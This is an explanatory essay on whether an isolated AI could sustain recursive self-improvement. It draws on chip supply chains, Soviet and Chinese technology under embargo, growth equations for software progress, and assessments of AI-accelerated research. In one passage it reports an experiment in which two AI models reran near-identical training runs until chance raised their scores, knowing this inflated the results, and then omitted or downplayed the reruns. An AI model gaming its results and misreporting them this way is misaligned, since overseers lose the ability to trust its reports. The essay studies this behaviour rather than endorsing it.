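Besides ideas, the players in these experiments needed only a computer and someone to pay them. Companies that train AI models need ideas too, but they also spend billions of dollars every few months on things that other people make. The Soviet Union during the Cold War and China since October 2022 have both had to build computers without some of those things. Both countries lost supplies but kept most of their access to published knowledge, which makes them a useful contrast with Tasmania, where people lost outside supplies and outside knowledge.

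### What an AI company buys

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detailed its purchases when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes its statement that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", or computing capacity. Anthropic rents most of its compute from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It has also signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion to use Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. The first three suppliers are also Anthropic's investors, customers and competitors, and it warned that they might put their own needs first.

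In a 10 November amendment to its filing, Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing and related infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), which covers a slightly earlier version of the filing, reports that $213.8 billion is conditional or comes with a right to terminate.

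The deals also involve a lot of electricity. InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* lists up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. The data centres also need transformers, switchgear, cooling equipment and often gas turbines, and buyers may wait years for a large transformer.

Customers and investors pay for all this. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, which would probably cover less than two years of its commitments if all other income stopped. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that training the best models costs so much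 that sales must eventually justify it, and that real-world use gives developers data and shows them what their models do badly. An AI that already controlled its own hardware would not need customers' money, but without customers it would lose the information they supply.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a business plan for recursive self-improvement and expects Anthropic to need even more compute than it has agreed to buy. The firm most openly pursuing recursive self-improvement therefore plans to depend more on suppliers in the coming years. But this is evidence about what it takes to keep up with well-supplied rivals, and a developer with no rivals might improve its models with far less.

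### Who makes the chips?

Engineers lay out a chip with specialised software, most of which comes from three companies: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A factory then builds the chip layer by layer on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch the pattern and add material. A packaging plant then joins the finished processor to stacks of fast memory.

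Few companies can do any of these jobs at the highest level. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's AI processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory. *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic relies on just a few makers of processors and memory, mainly in East Asia.

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by the consulting firm BCG and the American chip industry's trade association, SIA, measured how far each region specialises, using figures for 2019.

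| Stage | Largest shares |
|---|---|
| Design software and licensed designs | United States 74%, Europe 20% |
| Manufacturing equipment | United States 41%, Japan 32%, Europe 18% |
| Most advanced processors (below 10 nanometres) | Taiwan 92%, South Korea 8% |
| Memory chips | South Korea 44%, Japan 20% |
| Packaging and testing | China 38%, Taiwan 27% |

Taiwan's share of advanced processors has fallen because TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona and Intel has improved its own production. But no country leads at every stage.

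The machine that prints the finest patterns is probably the hardest to replace. It uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* names the Dutch company ASML as the only supplier. Inside the machine, a laser from the German firm Trumpf vaporises about 50,000 drops of molten tin every second, and the hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air would absorb this light, so it travels through a vacuum, where mirrors from Zeiss, also German, direct it onto the wafer. BCG and SIA count about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers in each machine. About a third of the suppliers are in the Netherlands, with just over a quarter each in North America and Asia.

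The technology took more than thirty years to develop. After early research in the United States and Japan, scientists first demonstrated it in 1986, and chip factories began using it for production in 2018. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 lists research spending of €4.7 billion a year and a workforce of more than 44,000 people of 143 nationalities.

Supplier counts are only a rough guide to what a chip maker needs. ASML chooses suppliers partly on price and could presumably manage with fewer. But the count leaves out the suppliers' own suppliers, as well as the chemicals and materials the chip factory uses every day. A single wafer requires more than 100 of these, according to McKinsey's *Creating a thriving chemical semiconductor supply chain in America*, and a shortage of any one can hold up production.

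### What would self-sufficiency cost?

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* estimates that giving every region its own complete supply chain would take at least $1 trillion in initial investment and raise chip prices by at least 35%. For the United States alone, *Proposed US Federal Policy Response*, by BENS, a group of business executives interested in national security, cites an industry estimate of more than $1 trillion in investment and $400 billion in government incentives over ten years. The US figure is as large as the global one perhaps because it seems to cover a decade of spending, while the global figure covers only the initial investment.

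Another trade body, SEMI (2025), calls complete self-sufficiency "economically impractical". These groups represent companies that profit from trade, so they have some reason to make self-sufficiency look expensive. Even so, a large country could afford the price they give. A trillion dollars over ten years is about a third of 1% of US output in that time, and Anthropic alone has made commitments of nearly that size, though over a longer period.

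The larger obstacle is know-how. A government can pay for an EUV factory, but it also needs people who know how to make the mirrors, and they are scattered across several countries. Even in the United States, which leads in design, about 40% of highly skilled chip workers were born abroad, according to BCG and SIA. The estimates cover the price of building the capacity but give little idea of how long it would take a country to learn to make everything it now buys.

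### How the Soviet Union came to copy IBM

The Soviet Union began building computers early and did it well. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a working electronic computer by 1951. His later BESM-6, which factories began delivering in the late 1960s, carried out about a million operations a second. The American CDC 6600, the fastest computer in the world when it appeared in 1964, was perhaps three times as fast.

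From about 1950, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The restrictions covered advanced computers, electronic components and the equipment for making them, but not published science. An institute in Moscow collected foreign journals and circulated summaries, and Soviet researchers knew roughly what their Western colleagues were doing.

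By the mid-1960s, Soviet factories were making many different computers, and most could not run one another's programs. IBM had just solved this problem with the System/360, a family of large and small machines that ran the same software. Soviet officials wanted a family of their own and considered developing their existing designs further or working with the British company ICL. By the end of 1969 they had decided to copy IBM's design, mainly because a machine that obeyed the same instructions could run the programs that IBM and its customers had already written. Lebedev objected that copying would keep the country permanently behind.

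IBM's manuals described what the machines did, but not how to manufacture the circuits. Engineers in the Soviet Union and its allied countries had to design their own circuits and then learn to make them reliably. By the time they began producing the first machines in about 1972, some seven years after IBM's first deliveries, IBM was already selling the next generation. Intel introduced its 8086 microprocessor in 1978, and a Soviet copy likewise followed years later, in the mid-1980s. Western estimates from the 1980s generally put the Soviet lag in computers and chips at between five and ten years, with a longer lag for the fastest machines.

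So the Soviet Union fell behind but kept improving its computers. It produced faster ones in every decade, and it did not lose the ability to make anything it had made before. Its policy of copying also guaranteed a lag at least as long as the time it needed to work out a design and start production, because a copier cannot start until the original is on sale.

Copying the leader also meant giving up alternatives. Soviet engineers had tried some unusual designs, including a computer that used base three instead of binary. After 1969 most of the money went to IBM-compatible machines, although military laboratories continued some separate designs. Derex and Boyd's players similarly abandoned the remedy they were developing when a visitor showed them a better one.

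### Was it the embargo or the plan?

The Soviet lag is poor evidence about isolation unless we can separate the effects of the embargo from those of central planning. A Soviet factory earned its bonuses by meeting an output target, so its managers had reason to keep making the old model. Customers took what the plan assigned them and couldn't switch to a better supplier. Many had to repair their own computers and write their own software.

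Cars offer a rough test, because the West did sell the Soviet Union a modern car factory. Under a 1966 agreement, Fiat helped build a huge plant at Tolyatti with a large amount of Western machinery. The plant began making a version of the Fiat 124 in 1970 and was still making close relatives of that car when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Soviet industry could therefore receive current technology and training and still fall behind within twenty years, so Soviet computers would probably have lagged even without an embargo.

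Japan's experience supports the same conclusion. Fujitsu and Hitachi also built IBM-compatible computers in the 1970s, and by the early 1980s theirs were about as good as IBM's. Japan had less than half as many people as the Soviet Union, so population size cannot explain the difference. Japanese companies competed with one another and sold their machines abroad, but they could also buy foreign equipment and expertise. Fujitsu, for instance, invested in a company founded by Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's main designers. Japan's success shows that copying IBM was not a mistake in itself, but because Japan had neither central planning nor an embargo, we can't tell from the comparison which of the two did more harm to Soviet computing.

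The embargo probably did the most damage in chip manufacturing. Soviet intelligence worked hard to get Western chip-making machines, which suggests that the domestic ones were much worse. In fields that needed little equipment, Soviet researchers stayed among the best in the world. A team in Moscow wrote Kaissa, which ran on a British computer and won the first world computer chess championship in 1974.

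### What did China lose in 2022?

China is a test case with less central planning. Its government directs a lot of investment, but private companies compete fiercely in AI, and many of them sell abroad.

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports of the fastest AI chips to China, which at first meant Nvidia's A100 and H100. It also restricted equipment for making advanced processors and memory, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories produce them. Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers of this equipment, added their own restrictions in 2023. China never had EUV machines, because the Dutch government had already refused to let ASML ship one.

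The United States then changed its chip rules repeatedly. Nvidia designed two versions for China, the A800 and H800, that exchanged data with neighbouring chips more slowly, but the United States banned these in October 2023. Nvidia's next version, the H20, had much less computing power. The US government restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need in December 2024, stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 it made licences possible for the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's chips because they wanted to build up domestic makers, so some of China's isolation has been its own choice.

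Chinese companies have had several ways around the restrictions:

- **Buying before a ban.** DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China for about a year. Chip factories stocked up on older lithography machines too, and in 2024 China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales.
- **Renting abroad.** A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore without importing any.
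- **Smuggling and intermediaries.** Nvidia chips reached China through resellers in other countries. TSMC also made large numbers of processors for a Chinese customer, and analysts later found them in AI chips made by Huawei, which was not allowed to buy from TSMC.

### What could Chinese factories make?

Without EUV machines, a factory has to print fine patterns with 193-nanometre light, whose wavelength is about fourteen times longer than that of EUV. It can do this by printing each fine layer in several passes, but that takes more time and ruins more chips. In 2023, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, used this method to make a Huawei phone processor of the generation known as 7 nanometres, which TSMC had reached in 2018. SMIC produced a somewhat denser phone chip in late 2025, but was still roughly five years behind TSMC.

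Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its 2025 CloudMatrix system linked 384 processors and had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's best 72-processor system, but used almost four times as much electricity. This works for a country that can build power stations quickly, but it requires many chips, and Huawei could not get enough of them. Software was also a problem. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into repeated failures and gone back to Nvidia's for training.

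China has also tried to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely. If it takes until 2030, China will still have taken far less time than ASML and its partners did. Its engineers had large advantages over an inventor working from nothing, since they knew that the method works and some of them had helped to build the original.

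### How far behind are Chinese models?

In AI models the gap is much smaller. Most comparisons measure it between "open-weight" models, which anyone can download, and closed ones, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open-weight model with the first closed model on the market to score at least as high on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

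Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI uses a different general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, covers only cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, also from China. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, some with public questions and some with private ones.

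| Comparison | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months |

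The difference between scores on public and private tests suggests that some open-weight developers, deliberately or not, have prepared their models for the well-known questions. The longer estimates may therefore be closer to the truth. As Raschka points out, American companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. The same could be true of Chinese companies.

These figures compare open models with closed ones, so they measure the effect of the chip controls only indirectly. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models, about three months further back than Kimi. Amazon can buy any chip it wants and designs its own. Access to the best chips clearly isn't enough to put a developer in the lead, although Amazon may have had commercial reasons not to give away its strongest model.

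The gap also did not keep growing after 2022. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes how far open models trailed in 2023, when the best open models were American and European. In December 2024 DeepSeek's V3 had a combined score of 94.1, almost matching the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. Two years later the gap was about the same or somewhat smaller on most of these measures. Even if the gap in months stays the same, the gap in ability can grow, because AI now improves more in a month than it used to.

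A score is also a poor guide to how widely a country can use its models. Running a model for millions of people takes many chips, and so does testing research ideas. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the shortage of advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Chinese developers have responded partly by getting more out of each chip, for example with models that use only a small part of their network for each word. This doesn't show how far such improvements can go on fixed hardware.

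### Catching up and going first

China is about five years behind in manufacturing chips but less than one year behind in AI models, most likely because knowledge about models spreads more easily. Researchers publish many of their methods, and rivals can download and study open-weight models. Rivals can also train their own models on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company of using about 24,000 fake accounts to do this. Even a developer that copies nothing learns from a competitor's success that a goal is achievable.

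*Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from whole economies. It uses Wikipedia to date and locate 54,079 inventions. For the past three centuries, one or two countries with less than a tenth of the world's people have produced half of them. Other countries became rich largely by adopting foreign inventions, and both postwar Japan and China grew quickly while inventing relatively little. The paper also estimates a model in which some barriers delay the use of foreign ideas and others delay research based on them. In these estimates, barriers to use explain almost nine-tenths of the differences in output per person in 1900, and barriers to research explain about half of the differences in invention in the twentieth century.

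If that is right, fast progress in a country that can still read foreign research is mainly evidence of how quickly it can catch up. Foreign research kept reaching the Soviet Union and China, like neutrons entering Yudkowsky's uranium pile from outside, so we cannot tell whether either country could have sustained its progress alone. The economists' data do suggest that size is not decisive, because countries with similar populations and output differ widely in how much they invent.

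China's record is strong evidence that a developer can improve without being able to buy everything the world sells. But China has 1.4 billion people, a complete range of heavy industry and a large chip industry, and it still imports materials and machines. An AI confined to one data centre would have none of this, even if it could read every paper. It would be more like a Chinese company that had bought its last shipment of chips and had no factory to make more.

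## Could an AI keep improving its software on the computers it already has?

A company that could no longer buy chips could still get more out of the ones it had. Better training methods produce a more capable model from the same compute, and more efficient code lets the same machines run more copies of a model. If AI does this work, each improvement provides more or better AI researchers to work on the next one. This software feedback loop needs less from the outside world than any other form of recursive self-improvement, because it requires electricity and working computers but no new hardware.

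AI has already made modest improvements to the software that runs on existing computers. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which the company's Gemini models write programs, test them and revise the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which freed an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It also improved some of the code used to train Gemini, which shortened the training by 1%.

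Much larger gains may be possible. By one common estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 by the age of thirty. By 2025 developers had used more than 10^26 operations to train a single model. The brain estimate could be a hundred times too high or too low, so the comparison is only weak evidence that learning can take much less computation than AI training now uses.

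### The equation for software progress

Economists who study growth describe the loop with a short equation. Let A be the level of software, measured so that A doubles when the same result needs half as much compute. Let R be the amount of research going on, and c a constant. Then:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

(Henrich's model also has a β, but the two are unrelated.)

The exponent λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. In the totem-pole game, for example, doubling a group from two players to four produced only about 1.5 times as many new combinations, assuming each player tried the same number of combinations. That is a λ of about 0.6. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Kremer's model of separated regions is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0, with people in place of AI researchers.

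While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does all of it on fixed hardware, doubling A lets twice as many AI researchers run on the same machines, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and the eleventh takes a quarter as long as the first. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first one. This is physically impossible, so some limit would have to break the pattern. With the values swapped, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and the eleventh takes four times as long as the first.

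Forecasters often combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/β, which is how many times software doubles when research input doubles. The loop speeds up if r is above 1. If r is below 1, software still improves without limit, but more and more slowly, unlike the reaction in Yudkowsky's uranium pile, which dies out. This equation, like Kremer's, has no term for forgetting, which is reasonable because computers copy software exactly. So even on pessimistic values of λ and β, an AI with working hardware would not lose its software advances the way the Tasmanians lost bone tools.

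### Experiments also need computers

This version of the equation assumes that research takes only thought. But AI researchers must also test their ideas by training models, which takes compute, and an isolated AI has a fixed amount of it. How much this matters depends on how easily more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, which is called the elasticity of substitution between the two.

Suppose that labour and compute count equally at the start, and that L and K are their amounts relative to that starting point. With an elasticity of 0.5, research input is:

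R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

If compute stays at 1, ten times as much labour raises R to only 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it to only 2, because the researchers end up waiting for results. An elasticity just below 1 gives a much higher ceiling, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. The table shows R on fixed compute.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
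| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No ceiling |

Progress doesn't necessarily speed up just because it has no ceiling. At an elasticity of 1, R is the square root of L × K, so doubling AI labour raises R by only 41%, and progress speeds up only if λ is more than twice β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, progress would speed up if research needed only labour, but because it also needs K, each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the last.

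However, better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new training method halves it, the same machines can run twice as many tests. K then rises along with A, and the original condition (λ greater than β) applies again. This works for ideas that researchers can test on small models, but not for ideas that show their value only in a training run as large as the data centre can support, because better software doesn't increase the number of such runs. Much of the disagreement about the software feedback loop is over how many ideas need runs that large.

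### What are the real values?

Nobody has measured λ and β for AI that does its own research, so forecasters estimate r from the past work of human researchers. Epoch AI's researchers compared the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency in several fields. They found an r of about 1.4 for image recognition and about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep unusually good records of the changes they test. The loop would speed up at the first value and slow down at the second.

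In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report for the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. If so, r is above 1, and the first systems able to do all AI research might create far more capable ones within months on fixed hardware. Eth and Davidson name two main obstacles, the limited compute for experiments and the months it can take to train each new model, and think both have plausible workarounds. For instance, a developer that doubles training efficiency can use the gain to train the next model in half the time instead of making it stronger.

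The historical estimates may be too high for an isolated AI, because past researchers also had more compute every year. An estimate that counts only people attributes to them some of the progress that came from the extra compute. Davidson and the economist Thomas Houlden later lowered the estimate for this reason and raised it for others. Their central value of r was 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. These percentages depend heavily on judgement, because the range for r extends well above and below 1.

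The elasticity is just as uncertain. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure it in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute had become cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and they looked at how much the companies had increased compute per researcher in response. A large increase suggests that compute can easily replace researchers, and vice versa. Their basic model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that a fixed supply of compute would not cap research. They then measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest current models. That number had grown much less, because the models had grown, and the elasticity came out at about zero, which would mean that adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing.

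Data from four companies over eleven years can't show which of these models is right. Companies also buy compute for reasons other than research, such as expected future sales, so their purchases are an imperfect guide to how much compute research needs. Whitfill has since argued, with Anson Ho of Epoch AI, that the question needs experiments rather than more analysis of old data. A company could, for example, give some of its teams much less compute than others and see how much more slowly they work.

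The evidence is better on whether software gains depend on scale. Epoch AI's researchers had estimated that new algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to reproduce that gain by training small models with and without the period's main inventions. The inventions they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and other inventions in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold. Most of the remainder came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design is modest in small models and grows with model size.

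So part of what looks like progress in software came from building bigger computers. An isolated AI in a large data centre would keep the transformer's advantage at that size, but the advantage would stop growing. The AI would also have trouble finding the next such invention, since its benefit might look negligible in small tests. This lowers the plausible value of r on fixed hardware, but it is unclear by how much, because researchers can often predict how an idea will do at a larger size by testing it at several small ones.

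### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a more direct test of what extra AI labour can do. Staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index of ability were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

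METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. The main estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

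A doubling of the pace can have causes other than automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration, of 90%, to April 2024. It roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers did most of the work on those models, so one good idea can apparently have as large an effect as the one METR now attributes mainly to automation. But METR's comparison period begins at about the time of the earlier acceleration, so the new acceleration is in addition to it.

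*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calculates that, if METR is right, AI must have increased research labour by far more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's ability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and compute was growing no faster than before. So to double the overall pace, algorithms had to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range she widens to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty. She assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, with an elasticity of 1, so labour must grow by the square of that speedup, or between 4 and 9 times. She then raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

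Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which Cotra considers surprisingly close. Such reports deserve some caution, because in a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

If labour and compute had started with equal weight and an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour on fixed hardware could not have made algorithms improve more than twice as fast. Her range of 2 to 3 is at or above that limit, so METR's main estimate counts against the most severe version of the compute bottleneck. The lower estimates, such as 1.4, are compatible with it.

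Her figures also suggest that if Anthropic's compute stopped growing, its models would at first still improve 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as they did before October 2025. If algorithms had to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, growth in training compute supplied between a third and a half of the old pace. The estimate removes that growth and assumes that algorithms keep improving as fast as they do now. They probably would not, because the company would no longer be adding compute for experiments and new ideas would keep getting harder to find.

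The acceleration might also grow. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding also concerns a company that expects large deliveries of new compute during that year, whereas an isolated AI would expect none.

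Anthropic is also a poor model of an isolated AI because it has customers and outside research to learn from, and people still direct its work. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff had seen "signs of life". The acceleration therefore doesn't show what AI can do by itself, only what it can add to a well-supplied team of experts.

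### A research test without the internet

Epoch AI came closer to testing an AI working alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 had to invent a new way to train a language model further after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with a method that humans had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the paper on that method. Each was limited to 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and had no internet access.

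On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Sol seemed to have achieved this gain by copying older methods it already knew. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

Both models hid how badly they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Someone in a laboratory can catch this, but only by checking everything. An isolated AI that built on its own inflated results would waste compute on methods that don't work, and the equation for software progress doesn't account for this waste.

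Knowing the published method did not solve the problem either. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra scored highest, with a method it derived from a partial version of the published one, while Fable 5.1 tried to build the published method and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. The models had trouble making a known idea work, which suggests that a lack of outside information was not the main thing holding them back.

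The comparison is partly unfair to the models, because Epoch AI chose a paper that had succeeded, and journals contain few of the ideas that human researchers try without success. A typical human team with the same compute might also have failed. The test also used only 3,000 chip-hours, which the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model supply in about an hour and a half, so an AI with a whole data centre could make thousands of such attempts. The test covered a single problem, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have done. Their result is good evidence that these particular systems could not have run the software loop unaided in 2026, but not that the loop is impossible.

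These findings are compatible with METR's. AI can multiply the work of people who choose the problems and check the answers without being able to replace them. An isolated AI would have to do the choosing and checking itself.

### What if the other loops are missing?

Outside a sealed data centre, better AI software can also lead to better chips, and sales of AI can pay for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedback loops in one model. Research in each sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and higher output finances more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI assumed that AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. It reached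 a singularity, when growth becomes infinite, within six years.

A simplified case with two sectors shows why 5% can matter so much. Suppose that software has returns r_S and chips have returns r_H, that AI does all software research and a share f of chip research, and that better chips go straight into use. Progress in each sector adds to the research done in both. The two together speed up if:

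r_S + f × r_H > 1

Chip research has had high returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found in 2020 that chip density had grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, while research effort had risen eighteenfold over the same period. Density therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which gives an r_H of about 5. If AI does 5% of that research, the chip sector adds 0.25 to the sum, and software needs an r_S of 0.75 instead of 1.

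An AI that can't get new chips loses that 0.25. If r_S were 0.8, as with Stockfish, progress would accelerate with the chip loop and gradually slow down without it. If r_S were 1.4, as in image recognition, progress would accelerate either way. The chip loop therefore determines whether progress accelerates only for a middle range of r_S, but many published estimates for software fall in or near that range.

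The loop through the economy also disappears, because an isolated AI has no customers whose money could pay for more research. The paper also finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if AI learns to do the remaining tasks quickly enough. An isolated AI can't rely on this result, because it might learn every task involved in designing a chip and still have nowhere to make one. The simulation's six years are therefore weak evidence about a sealed data centre.

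Trammell and Korinek reached a related conclusion in an earlier review of the economics of advanced AI. If machines could do all production work, including building more machines, economic growth would rise dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not bring it about "in isolation", meaning without automated production as well. But they were studying economic growth, and an AI could become much more capable while producing very little.

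The loop in algorithms is also faster than the others. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts it at a few months and the others at five to twenty years. A rival with the same software and a steady supply of new chips would eventually get ahead of an isolated AI, much as Hanson expected connected competitors to do. But if r_S is well above 1, the isolated AI could make most of its progress before the rival finished its next chip factory.

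## Do a million copies of an AI count as a large society?

A sealed data centre could run thousands or even millions of copies of one AI model, each working on its own problem and sharing its results with the rest. If those copies count as a population, the AI could be cut off from the outside world without being isolated in the way the Tasmanians were.

Dwarkesh Patel put this idea to Henrich in a March 2025 podcast interview, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. He argued that AIs would be far better than people at accumulating culture, and suggested that people would be like the isolated Tasmanians by comparison. People spend their first two decades learning what others already know, whereas a developer can copy a trained model with all its knowledge. AIs might also pass their internal states to one another directly instead of putting everything into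 words, and their numbers could grow as fast as the supply of computers.

He thought that companies staffed by AIs could also avoid a common kind of decline. Nobody knows exactly which qualities make a company such as SpaceX work well, so nobody can reproduce them, and the company may lose those qualities as people leave. If the staff were AIs, someone could copy the whole team a thousand times and compare it with teams that work differently.

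Henrich agreed that this "holds great potential for expanding the collective brain", though he said he had no strong opinions about it. His doubts were mostly about where new ideas would come from. He said that many inventions began as copying mistakes and others came from chance meetings. He cited a study which found that Silicon Valley companies were more likely to cite each other's patents if their employees went to the same coffee shops. Wars, epidemics, bad weather and economic crises also keep giving human societies new problems. Henrich worried that a population of AIs might be too uniform and have too few such shocks. He was also wary of very exact copying, because a way of working that suits one decade may not suit the next. But he accepted that running many different versions could solve this.

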